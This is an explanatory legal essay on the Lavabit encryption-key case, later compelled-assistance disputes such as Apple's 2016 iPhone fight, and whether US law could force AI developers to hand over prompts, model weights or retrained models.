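# The Lavabit case and government power to make AI developers hand over model weights or secrets

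## How Lavabit came to hand over its keys and close

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service that the programmer Ladar Levison ran from Dallas, Texas. In the summer of 2013 the FBI was investigating one of its customers, Edward Snowden, who had just given journalists secret documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The agents wanted a running record of whom Snowden wrote to and when. Because Lavabit encrypted its traffic, they demanded the private keys that would decrypt it. Those keys also protected every other customer. Levison resisted for nearly six weeks. After a federal judge fined him and the company for contempt, he handed over the keys on 7 August 2013 and then shut the service down.

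The case matters beyond email because a court made a company that nobody suspected of a crime give up the secret its whole business depended on. In 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it open the iPhone of a dead mass shooter, Justice Department lawyers cited Lavabit and suggested in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead. *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) reprinted the footnote. In a statement forwarded to a mailing list (Walton, 2016, *Statement on Lavabit Citation in Apple Case*), Levison called the citation misleading because the appeals court in his own case had never ruled that the government could lawfully take the keys.

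AI developers hold a similar secret in their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic if it did not let the military use its technology on the government's terms. The act is a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The threat concerned the use of Anthropic's models, not a copy of their weights. A demand for the weights would look much more like the demand on Lavabit.

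### Two kinds of encryption, five pairs of keys

Lavabit gave its paying customers two layers of encryption. Storage encryption scrambled the messages on its servers, so that in theory nobody, including Lavabit, could read them without the customer's password. Few providers offered this at the time, and it was the company's selling point. Transport encryption protected data moving between the customer's computer and the server. Lavabit used SSL for this, the older name for the TLS protocol that secures ordinary websites. The legal dispute was mainly over the transport encryption.

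SSL relies on pairs of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which locks data, but only the server's owner has the private key, a secret number that unlocks it. *In Re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeals court's opinion in the case, compared the public key to a padlock that anyone can snap shut and only one person can open. A connection begins with a "handshake", in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and the customer's program sends the server a secret locked with the public key. The server unlocks that secret with its private key, and both sides use it to derive the session keys that encrypt the rest of the conversation.

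An outsider with a copy of the private key can therefore read the traffic as it passes, or pose as the server and sit unnoticed between it and the customer. If the outsider recorded last month's encrypted traffic, a key obtained today may also decrypt the recorded handshakes and then everything that followed them. Agee made this point and added that some available technologies can prevent it. With these, the two machines agree on temporary keys for each session, which can't be reconstructed from the long-term private key.

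The two layers were also connected, because the passwords that unlocked customers' stored mail traveled through the transport channel. Someone who could read the channel could get a customer's password and, with a copy of the stored messages, read those too.

The demand affected Lavabit's other customers because, for technical and financial reasons, they all shared the same five key pairs. Lavabit had one pair for each mail protocol (the technical method by which a mail program talks to a server) that it supported, and exposing a single pair could affect all of the more than 400,000 users. In their opening brief on appeal, *In re: Under Seal*, Lavabit's lawyers Binnall, Samuel and colleagues (2013) compared the demand to making a hotel surrender the master key to all its rooms. They added that Lavabit also used the keys to sign messages and software, so anyone holding them could pass off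 either as the company's own.

### From the first order to the warrant

Levison complied with some of the government's requests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, a court ordered Lavabit on 10 June 2013, the day after Snowden publicly identified himself, to disclose names, addresses, payment records and connection logs for one account. Lavabit received a grand jury subpoena for billing and subscriber details and supplied them. It had warned customers in its privacy policy that it would disclose information about an individual user if the law compelled it to.

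On 28 June, a magistrate judge signed a pen/trap order, which lets the government record who communicates with whom and when, but not what they say. The order ran for sixty days and required Lavabit to give the technical help needed to install and use the recording device. FBI agents went to see Levison the same day. By Agee's account, Levison told them he could not provide the data because the customer had switched on encryption, but left them believing that he could decrypt it and would not, because Lavabit did not want to defeat its own system. By the end of the day the government had obtained a second order, which required Lavabit to hand over the data unencrypted or risk criminal contempt.

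Accounts differ on when the government first asked for the keys. On 16 July 2013, Levison told the trial judge that there had never been an explicit demand for them. The earliest request that Agee describes came in a conference call on 10 July. But in Democracy Now!'s interview *Lavabit Founder* (2014), Levison said the agents demanded the keys at that first meeting, and Lavabit's appeal brief also describes an early spoken demand. A statement to a judge less than three weeks after the meeting is better evidence than an interview ten months later, so the later version deserves some caution.

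For eleven days after the first orders, Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On 9 July the district court ordered him to appear and explain why it should not hold him in contempt. He replied that he would not travel to Virginia unless the government paid, and prosecutors issued a grand jury subpoena that allowed them to cover the trip. The subpoena also called for the keys, but prosecutors later withdrew it.

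On 13 July Levison made a counter-offer. Lavabit would itself collect the customer's login and logout times, the internet address used to connect, and certain non-content headers from future emails, and pass these to the FBI. He wanted $2,000 for the work. He would deliver the data at the end of the sixty days, or intermittently before then as his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500.

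The government refused the offer because it wanted the data in real time and could not have checked the accuracy of what a plainly hostile provider chose to send. Levison answered that the order did not require real-time access. On appeal, his lawyers presented the offer as a reasonable compromise and did not mention its price. The order did allow for reasonable expenses, though Levison never asked the court for any. The offer would have spared the other customers entirely, which was a strong point in its favor. Its weakness was that investigators would have had to trust a man who had spent two weeks avoiding them.

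Three days later, on 16 July, the government obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, the US law on government access to communications and records that service providers hold. The warrant covered everything needed to decrypt the customer's communications, expressly including SSL keys, and everything needed to decrypt the data stored in the account. Levison appeared without a lawyer at the hearing that day before Judge Claude Hilton. He said he had always agreed to the recording device and objected only to giving up the keys, because that would expose all the secure traffic on his network, including his own administrative traffic.

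Hilton did not decide whether the pen/trap order alone covered the keys, since he had just issued a warrant for them. He said only that the order might or might not reach that far, so Levison overstated this when he recalled the judge agreeing with him. Levison then let the FBI install its device, which was of little use because much of what it captured was ciphertext and it could not identify which part belonged to the customer under investigation.

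How much data the FBI could not get without the keys is still disputed. In the 2014 interview, Levison said a prosecutor had conceded at the appeal hearing that only login and logout times were unavailable without them, because mail between providers traveled unencrypted. Agee's opinion does not mention this concession. If Levison is right, the government was asking for access to every user's traffic to get a fairly small amount of additional data.

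### The printout, the fine and the surrender

Levison hired lawyers again, and they asked the court to cancel the warrant. They argued that it was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, that the keys were not material to the investigation, and that the demand placed an undue burden on the business. Prosecutors replied that Lavabit was already under four separate legal obligations to produce the keys. On 1 August Hilton sided with the prosecutors. He called the warrant very narrow and specific, and thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other users' data, even though the keys would make that possible. He gave Lavabit until five o'clock the next afternoon to hand over the keys.

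On 2 August Levison gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type that was largely illegible. Each key had 512 characters, according to IVN's *Feds Told Email Service to Hand Over Encryption Keys for Investigation* (2013), so an agent would have had to type 2,560 characters without error. The government asked for a standard electronic file by the morning of 5 August and got no reply.

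That day prosecutors asked for a fine of $5,000 a day until Lavabit produced usable keys, and Hilton granted it. The fine was for civil contempt, which is meant to force compliance rather than punish, so it would end once Lavabit obeyed. Levison has complained that the judge ruled without hearing from his side, although his lawyer had said he wanted to object. Two days later, on 7 August, Levison delivered a disk with the keys in electronic form. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data on its target. Elmer-DeWitt put the cost of the delay at $10,000, which equals two days of fines. It is less clear whether Levison ever paid, since in April 2014 Agee wrote only that Levison and the company still faced potential assessments.

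Lavabit went offline on 8 August, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the closure to the 7th, the day Levison handed over the disk. On either date, Levison shut Lavabit down after he had provided the keys, as Agee stated in a footnote.

Levison closed Lavabit after handing over its keys because, as Binnall and colleagues explained, he did not believe he could run the service in good faith while the government could secretly spy on people who had paid him to prevent that. The court had also forbidden him to tell anyone, so customers, business partners and the authority that vouched for Lavabit's keys would have kept believing the system was secure while he kept taking money for it.

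Levison's explanation in 2014 was angrier. He accused prosecutors of "bold-faced lies" and said he could not trust them with that kind of access. He pointed to court papers unsealed that week, which he read as showing that the government had also sought the customer's encrypted data, user-level keys and Lavabit's source code. From this he inferred that agents meant to capture passwords and open old mail. He said they dropped the request for source code once the service had closed. The July warrant gives his inference some support, because it covered stored data, which goes well beyond the metadata that a pen/trap order allows. But it covered the stored data of only one account, and it does not show that the FBI planned to read anyone else's mail, which was Levison's larger charge.

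### The gag and the popular version

Levison closed Lavabit after handing over its keys, but most people remember him closing it rather than give them up. That version began on the day of the closure, when almost nobody could have known about the handover. Levison's notice to customers said he had to choose between becoming complicit in crimes against the American people and walking away from nearly ten years of work. It did not mention keys. The lawyer Jennifer Granick (2013), writing that day for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, inferred that he had shut down "rather than cooperate". Democracy Now!'s *Owner of Snowden's Email Service on Why He Closed Lavabit*, broadcast the following week, made the same claim in its headline, and Levison, who was in the studio, could not correct it. He later told a reporter for WNYC's *Lavabit Founder Talks about Snowden While Under a Gag Order*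 (2013) that he had to pretend any pending case did not exist.

The court unsealed most of the papers on 2 October 2013, but mistaken accounts of the closure continued. Five days later, IVN reported that Levison had complied only after closing, which reverses the order. Even *H&B Client Files Brief in Apple Privacy Case* (2016), from his own lawyers at Binnall Law Group, described a company that shuttered its service rather than give the government unfettered access to its customers' accounts. The same firm had written in its appeal brief that Lavabit provided the keys and also shut down. Lavabit's filing in the Apple case, quoted in VentureBeat's *Encrypted email service Lavabit rises from the dead to file brief*, likewise states that the company "surrendered the private encryption key" and "then chose to cease operation". Levison refused to keep running a service whose keys the government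 held, but the government already had the keys and could still use them on traffic it had intercepted.

After the handover became public, the authority that had issued Lavabit's keys revoked them, warning the public to stop trusting them. Levison was still barred from naming the customer. In April 2014 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government had been entitled to the keys, and the customer's identity stayed under seal. In March 2016 the government accidentally revealed it by releasing case documents with one email address left visible, Ed_Snowden@lavabit.com, as Techdirt's *Apparent Redaction Failure Leads To Government Confirming Target Of Lavabit Investigation* (2016) reported. Hilton lifted the remaining gag on 13 June 2016, after what Levison counted as five attempts in three years, and Levison confirmed the name later that month.

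He relaunched Lavabit on 20 January 2017 with a new design. At its highest security setting, the customer's device encrypts the mail, and the company holds no key that can decrypt it.

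## What the courts decided about compelled assistance, and what they left open

On 16 April 2014, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled on Levison's appeal. It upheld the contempt finding but did not decide whether the government can force a company to surrender its private keys. Lavabit had raised its main arguments too late, so the judges did not consider them. Both sides had argued the question at length, however, and the same arguments are likely to come up again in any later dispute over a company's secrets.

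### Did the statute cover the keys?

The dispute was about compelled assistance, a legal duty on someone who is not a suspect to help the government carry out an order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013) argues that Lavabit had to give the FBI its private keys under the law on pen/trap orders. That law requires a provider to supply "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" when a court directs it to, and the brief argues that the keys were necessary because the FBI's device was useless on Lavabit's encrypted traffic without them.

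The first difficulty is determining what the help must be necessary for. A pen register records the addressing information on outgoing messages, and a trap-and-trace device does the same for incoming ones. For email, one machine usually does both, but Congress wrote a separate duty to assist for each. Section 3124(a) covers help needed for the "installation" of a pen register, while section 3124(b) covers help with a trap-and-trace device, "including installation and operation". The difference dates from 1986, when tracing a call took more work from the telephone company than recording the number dialed. Congress extended the definitions to the internet in 2001 but left the two duties unchanged.

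Binnall and colleagues, Levison's lawyers, argued that "installation" means attaching the device, so a provider might have to tell agents which cable to use but need not make the surveillance succeed. Prosecutors replied that installing something means setting it up for use, and that the statute defines a pen register as a device that "records or decodes" addressing information. On their reading, a device that could not decode Lavabit's traffic was not a pen register, so nobody had yet installed one. But Lavabit's *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2013) pointed out that the prosecutors themselves had written that the FBI "installed" the device before the keys arrived.

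Prosecutors had a stronger argument under section 3124(b), because the keys plainly help a device to operate. Levison's lawyers pointed to the wording of both sections, which refer to installing or operating the device "unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. They argued that a provider must therefore help the device run without the target noticing, but need not make it effective. This reading is strained, because Congress can hardly have meant to make providers help with devices that go unnoticed but capture nothing useful.

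Lavabit's better argument concerned how much power the government was claiming. The Supreme Court has said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make drastic changes through vague or minor provisions. Binnall and colleagues found it unthinkable that Congress would have let the government take a key to every customer's communications without saying so clearly. They also pointed to the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law in which Congress required telephone carriers to build their networks so that police can tap them, but left out email providers.

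Prosecutors answered with the same law's 1994 committee reports, which said that a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it had supplied the encryption and could undo it. Lavabit met both conditions for its transport encryption. But the reports, as the prosecutors quoted them, mention only decryption, and a duty to decrypt one customer's traffic is much smaller than a duty to hand over the key to everyone's. Levison could have met the smaller duty by collecting the data himself, as he had offered to do.

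That offer also bears on whether the keys were "necessary". The U.S. Department of Justice conceded that agents are usually happy to let a provider use its own equipment, and that providers can keep their keys by setting up their systems to carry out such orders. Lavabit estimated that the programming would take twenty to forty hours. On 1 August, 34 days after the order, its lawyer told the judge that the work had not begun and would take a week or more. Levison's lawyers found the complaint about this delay odd, since the government had turned the offer down more than two weeks before. The prosecutors were defending a demand for keys from a provider that had not done the job itself, which leaves room for a more cooperative company to keep its secret.

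### The other customers and the business

Lavabit also objected that, even if the statute covered the keys, the demand amounted to a general warrant, which lets officials search without naming what they are looking for. Binnall and colleagues added that under the Fourth Amendment a warrant may cover only the fruits, tools or evidence of a crime, and that Lavabit's keys were innocent business secrets, like the formula for Coca-Cola.

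Prosecutors replied that the warrant named exactly what Lavabit had to produce. They said other customers' data would pass briefly through the device's memory, and a computer would discard it before any human saw it. Any agent who looked at that data would be committing a crime, they argued, and courts do not strike down warrants because officers might break the law. They answered the comparison with a hotel's master key by saying that Lavabit had chosen to run a hotel with no other keys.

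This was a reasonable answer about what agents were allowed to do, but it was weaker on what they would be able to do. Lavabit noted that the government had offered no evidence of how its device worked, and that a judge of the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance had already found the government exceeding limits on another program. Nobody outside the government could have checked whether agents stayed within the limits in this case.

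Levison's last objection was that compliance would destroy his business. His lawyers said he would have to deceive his customers or close. Prosecutors pointed out that he had not told the trial judge this. In his motion, he had said only that the business "could be destroyed" and had asked, as a fallback, to replace the keys afterwards at the government's expense. The government agreed to a replacement and put the cost at perhaps $100. His lawyers answered that the surveillance would last at least sixty days and that prosecutors could renew it just by certifying that it was still relevant to an investigation. A new key would also not protect traffic that the FBI had already recorded.

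The law professor Orin Kerr thought Lavabit's case was weak because the government needed only one of its demands to stand. He considered the grand jury subpoena the hardest to defeat, because a grand jury can demand almost anything unless the demand is unduly burdensome, abusive or oppressive. In a passage that the lawyer Scott Greenfield quoted in Simple Justice's *The Lavabit Brief* (2013), Kerr wrote that Lavabit was calling the subpoena oppressive "precisely because it would work". He argued that if a company's ideology or business strategy could make a subpoena oppressive, any company could exempt itself by announcing such an ideology or strategy.

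Greenfield replied that ruining a lawful business is a burden whatever the owner thinks of the government. The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned whether Lavabit's design was aimed at the government. Techdirt's *Lavabit Case Shows Why We Need Tech Literate Judges* quoted Felten's comparison of two companies. At one, an employee copies user data because of a court order, and at the other, an employee does so because a drug cartel has bribed or threatened him. The copying is technically the same in both cases, so a design that stops the cartel will also stop the court. Felten was right about the engineering, but Kerr's legal point still holds. A bank must open its vault for a valid warrant, even though the vault is built in a way that keeps out police as well as robbers.

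Kerr soon lost his strongest argument, because prosecutors had withdrawn the subpoena and acknowledged in their brief that the contempt finding did not depend on it. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr called this very helpful to Lavabit, since it removed the most straightforward reason why Levison had to give up the keys. He still found the government's brief "mostly pretty solid on the law", and he said the case could be decided on procedure alone because Lavabit had never asked the trial judge to cancel the pen/trap order.

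### How the appeals court avoided the question

The procedural point was forfeiture, which means that a party loses an argument on appeal because it did not make it in the lower court. Agee, writing for all three judges, began with Levison's one-sentence remark on 16 July about what surrendering the keys would do to his network. This was the only objection Lavabit made to giving up the keys under the pen/trap order. Agee called it a "vague statement of personal preference". It gave the trial judge no hint that Lavabit doubted his power under the statute, the claim it made on appeal. On 1 August, Lavabit's lawyer also conceded that the government was entitled to the information it wanted.

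Levison's lawyers had a decent reply. At the July hearing, prosecutors had told Judge Hilton that they obtained the warrant to "avoid litigating" whether the pen/trap order covered the keys. Lavabit then spent its effort on the warrant. It seems harsh to fault Levison, who had no lawyer at the time, for dropping a question that the prosecutors and the judge had both just set aside.

Agee was not persuaded, because prosecutors had kept relying on the pen/trap order in writing and Hilton had named it alongside the warrant as a basis for his 1 August order to hand over the keys. Lavabit had lawyers by then, and they did not object. It also made no difference to Agee that Levison had earlier represented himself, that the question might be purely legal, or that the public cared about the answer. He thought great public interest was, if anything, a reason to wait for a case that the parties had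 argued properly from the start.

An appeals court can sometimes correct a mistake that nobody objected to. In the Fourth Circuit, a party seeking such a correction must show "plain error", meaning an obvious mistake that affected its substantial rights and seriously harmed the fairness or reputation of the proceedings, and in a civil case it must show even more. Lavabit never argued that the trial court had plainly erred, even in its reply, filed after prosecutors had raised the standard. Agee therefore treated the argument as abandoned.

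It would probably have failed anyway. Prosecutors noted that Lavabit's own lawyers had described the issues as new to the courts, and a judge's mistake is unlikely to be obvious when no court has answered the question.

Hilton had found Lavabit in contempt for disobeying both the pen/trap order and the warrant. One valid ground is enough to uphold a contempt finding, and Lavabit had lost its chance to challenge the pen/trap order, so Agee did not consider whether the warrant was lawful. He also left the general-warrant argument undecided, under the rule that courts should not decide constitutional questions when they can settle a case without them.

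The decision binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, but only on procedural points. A company there must state its specific legal objection to the trial judge, and it cannot overturn a contempt finding by challenging only one of two independent grounds. Hilton's order to produce the keys also survived, but a trial judge's order does not bind other courts, so neither ruling establishes that the pen/trap statute covers private keys.

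Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, published on the day of the ruling, called it an open question whether and when the government can compel a company to disclose its keys. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* described the decision as "less than it seems". But a lawyer can truthfully write that an appeals court upheld sanctions against a company for withholding its keys, and a reader who doesn't look up the opinion will assume that the court approved the demand for them.

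### New York Telephone and the limits on assistance

The main Supreme Court precedent on compelled assistance, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), is older than the pen/trap statute. FBI agents investigating illegal gambling wanted a telephone company's help installing pen registers. No statute then dealt with such requests, so the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the further orders needed to carry out their lawful decisions. The Supreme Court sided with the government. Courts have since drawn three factors from its opinion: how closely the company is connected to the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and how much the government needs its help.

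The telephone company had a weak case on closeness, need and burden. Suspects were using its lines, the FBI could not have done the job without its help, and the order provided for full reimbursement and required little effort and no disruption. Lavabit was just as close to the investigation in its case, since the target's messages passed through its servers. But it could have made a much stronger argument on burden and, because of Levison's counter-offer, on need. Prosecutors accepted in 2013 that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties, but denied that losing a business model counted as one.

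The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states, has ruled both ways on how much help the government can demand from a company. In 1980 it upheld an order that made a telephone company program its equipment to trace calls. In 2003 it ruled for a company whose in-car communication system the FBI wanted to use as a listening device, because customers could not use the service while agents were listening. Levison's lawyers cited the 2003 case to argue that help does not involve "a minimum of interference" if it stops the company from operating. The comparison is imperfect because Lavabit's email would have kept working while the FBI used the keys, and customers would have noticed nothing. They would have lost the privacy they were paying for, but the court did not decide in either case whether that counts as interference.

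### The Apple dispute

In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California, Sheri Pym, used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would disable security features on one iPhone, so that the FBI could guess its passcode. The phone belonged to the employer of Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple asked Pym to cancel the order, arguing that Congress had never given courts this power and that the software would endanger other customers.

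The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) argued that the order would be no great burden for Apple, which had 100,000 employees and had itself estimated that the work might need as few as six of them for two weeks. It also stressed that the order was modest, because it concerned a single phone, let Apple keep the software at its headquarters, and did not require Apple to give the government a "master key".

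In footnote 9 of the same document, the government's lawyers raised the possibility of a much bigger demand. They wrote that the FBI could not modify the phone's software itself without Apple's source code and the private key Apple uses to sign its software. The government had not demanded these because it thought Apple would like that even less, they explained, but if Apple preferred, handing them over might take less of its programmers' time. They then cited the Lavabit decision as upholding sanctions against a company over its private key.

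That account of the result was accurate, but it omitted that Lavabit lost because it had forfeited its arguments. The two cases also involved different laws, since Agee's opinion does not discuss the All Writs Act. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' assurance that they did not want a master key. iPhones accept new software only if Apple has signed it, so anyone with the source code and the signing key could prepare modified software for many iPhones. Lavabit, which had filed a brief supporting Apple, had been in much the same position in 2013.

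On 29 February 2016, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, had already refused a similar request to make Apple help unlock an iPhone in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act does not let courts give the government a power Congress has not granted, because judges would then be legislating. Apple said it was the first time a judge had questioned whether the act could support such orders. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the Supreme Court had long read the act broadly, and that courts should infer nothing from Congress's failure to pass a law. It also correctly noted that Orenstein's ruling did not bind other courts.

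Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, the day before Pym was due to hear arguments, the government asked her to postpone because someone had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. In April it dropped the Brooklyn request too, after someone supplied the passcode. The government had told Pym that only Apple could remove the barriers, so this weakened its argument on the third factor.

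No published appeals court ruling up to 2026 appears to have settled whether the government can compel a company to hand over the private key that protects all its customers. Trial judges may have decided the question in secret, since pen/trap orders are normally sealed and the companies that receive them are usually forbidden to discuss them.

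## Whether the same reasoning reaches AI model weights

Prosecutors argued in 2013 that Lavabit had to hand over its secret because they had a valid order that was useless without it. That argument would apply only partly to a demand for AI model weights.

Like a private key, model weights already exist as a file, so copying them takes little work. A developer asked for a copy could not object, as Apple did in 2016, that the government wanted it to write new software. Disclosing weights or keys can also put people other than the suspect at risk. Lavabit's keys exposed all of its customers, and a malicious person who obtained a capable model could harm people who have never used the model.

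But a company can replace a key it has surrendered and so protect what customers send afterwards, whereas no one can revoke a copy of a model's weights. The copy runs without contacting the developer and keeps working after the developer has trained a better model.

The FBI also wanted Lavabit's keys only to get one customer's data. A government that asks for weights usually wants the model's abilities, and every copy has all of them. But a copy of the weights would not let agents read customers' conversations, which the developer stores separately. Lavabit's most sympathetic argument, the privacy of its other customers, would therefore be much weaker for an AI developer. The developer would have to argue instead that handing over the weights risks theft, misuse and the loss of its most valuable asset.

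Whether the law lets the government compel a developer to help depends on what the government asks for. In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a chatbot on its own servers, and the FBI suspects a customer of using it to write malware that shut down a hospital's computers. The FBI first asks for the customer's prompts and the chatbot's replies, then for a copy of the weights to find out what else the model could have given him. Later the military decides to use the model against the hackers he worked with, and demands a version retrained to no longer refuse to write malware.

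### The suspect's prompts

The FBI would almost certainly get the prompts. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies are the "contents" of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act, so the government needs a warrant for them. It makes no difference that one party is a machine. For more than twenty years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, and some have treated search queries as contents.

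The government seems to agree. Abdalla (2026) recounts in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that in 2025 it obtained a warrant in a child safety case to make OpenAI identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer. The application, by a Homeland Security agent in Portland, Maine, cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn would treat this as a concession that the act covers AI companies, though she admits that the agent may just have reused his template for email warrants. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok.

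The FBI does not need the All Writs Act because the statute fits so well. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is irrelevant because it concerns supplies for national defense, not evidence.

The warrant raises none of Lavabit's main difficulties, because the developer can find one account and copy its contents without exposing anyone else's. But it carries a different risk, because if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a certain prompt, it can presumably list every account that did. Pfefferkorn compares this with geofence warrants, which require a company to identify every phone that was in a certain place. These grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

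AI developers have a similar choice, since they can't hand over what they haven't kept. Abdalla also mentions encryption to protect prompts. But if a developer encrypted its customers' chats and kept a key that unlocked all of them, the FBI could ask for that key, and the dispute would closely resemble Lavabit's.

### A copy of the weights

The Stored Communications Act does not fit the weights well, because they are neither a customer's communications nor records about customers. Prosecutors could cite the 2013 warrant, issued under the same act, which covered Lavabit's own keys, but the government needed those keys to read what the customer had sent. An AI developer can hand over readable prompts and replies without disclosing the weights. The pen/trap statute would not help prosecutors either, since it requires assistance with recording who communicates with whom.

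A grand jury subpoena would be harder to resist, and Orin Kerr thought the same was true for Lavabit. Copying a file takes little work, so the developer would have to persuade a judge that losing control of its main asset is itself a burden.

Under the All Writs Act, the FBI could easily show that the developer is close to the investigation, since the suspect used its model. The FBI would have a harder time showing that it needs the weights, because the developer could run the tests itself or let agents run them on its machines. A developer that offered supervised tests at the outset would have a much better case than Levison, who made his counter-offer late.

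The military has a broader statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes several powers in Title I. The priority power lets the government have its orders filled first when it buys something a company already sells. The government uses this power routinely, but here it would only get the military faster access to the chatbot. The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract. The allocation power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used it to ration metals such as aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

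Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use these powers to demand a product that a company does not already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe it can, but he thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. A federal regulation gives him some support, since it lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court is skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, also gives him some support.

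Rozenshtein applied this distinction to two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. One was to supply its model, Claude, without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, and the other was to retrain it. He thought the government could plausibly describe Claude without those terms as the same product on different conditions, and that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, was more doubtful. He said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government had never used the law to dictate a company's terms of service, and he did not expect it to win in court.

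A demand for weights is harder to classify. The weights already exist, so the developer need not make anything. But a company that sells only access to a chatbot can argue that it supplies answers and has never supplied the weights to a customer. The government would reply that the allocation power covers materials and facilities whether or not they are for sale.

The developer could also appeal to the DPA's history. The 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An order to hand over weights looks a lot like a requisition. The government could answer that it would be buying a copy and the developer would keep the original. That answer is weak when the property is a secret, because most of a secret's value lies in nobody else having it.

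Title I also requires the president to make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It is odd to call model weights scarce when their owner can copy them at will. Government lawyers would probably say that the findings are required for rationing a material across a whole market, not for an order to one company.

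A developer that disobeyed a DPA order could face criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. That approach is sensible in a dispute over contract terms but risky for weights, because a company that hands over a copy and later wins cannot be sure of getting every copy back. The developer would need the court to act before the order's deadline.

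The DPA may soon lapse, as it did in October and November 2025. A stopgap spending law moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (bill text in the Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law was signed on 2 September. Congress does not appear to have passed another extension by 5 December.

A bill before the House would renew the act for longer, to 2031, but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but as of August the Congressional Research Service had identified no matching Senate bill. The president can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens the limit.

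### A model retrained without its refusals

The communications statutes would not help the military get a retrained model. They let the government make a provider disclose data or give technical help with surveillance, but they contain nothing about rebuilding the provider's product. The nearest comparison under the All Writs Act is the order to make Apple write software for the FBI, which no appeals court reviewed.

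The DPA would give the government a firmer basis because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, Congress wrote it to compel production, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps. But he thought retraining a model looked much more like making a new product than changing contract terms did. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this. Dodge told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

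A government that already had the weights would not need to win this argument, because its own engineers could retrain the model. Justice Department lawyers offered Apple a similar choice in footnote 9. A developer that refuses to retrain its model should therefore expect the government to demand the weights instead and to describe that as less of a burden, although the only burden it would reduce is the hours of work.

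### Speech and property

A developer's most ambitious argument against being forced to retrain a model rests on the First Amendment. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites that expressed a message she disagreed with. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden, then a third-year law student, applies this ruling to Claude. Anthropic writes a long statement of values, which it calls a constitution, and trains Claude to follow it. Özden argues that writing the constitution is plainly speech, that training involves many human judgments about how to express it, and that the weights are the finished work. On this view, forcing Anthropic to train a model on values it rejects is like forcing the designer to make the website.

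The comparison has weaknesses. Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court never had to decide what counts as expression, and the government would not concede this about a file of numbers. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Özden also assumes that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was more likely asking for different contract terms, which would not require Anthropic to express anything new.

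Another objection is that the argument would protect too much. If training is speech, a law about the values a company may train into its models has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Özden gives the example of a law against training civilian robots to kill. He answers that lawmakers could forbid the killing instead, and that without any protection Congress could require every model to praise the president. His answer is fair for robots but less convincing for chatbots, whose words are often the harm that lawmakers want to prevent.

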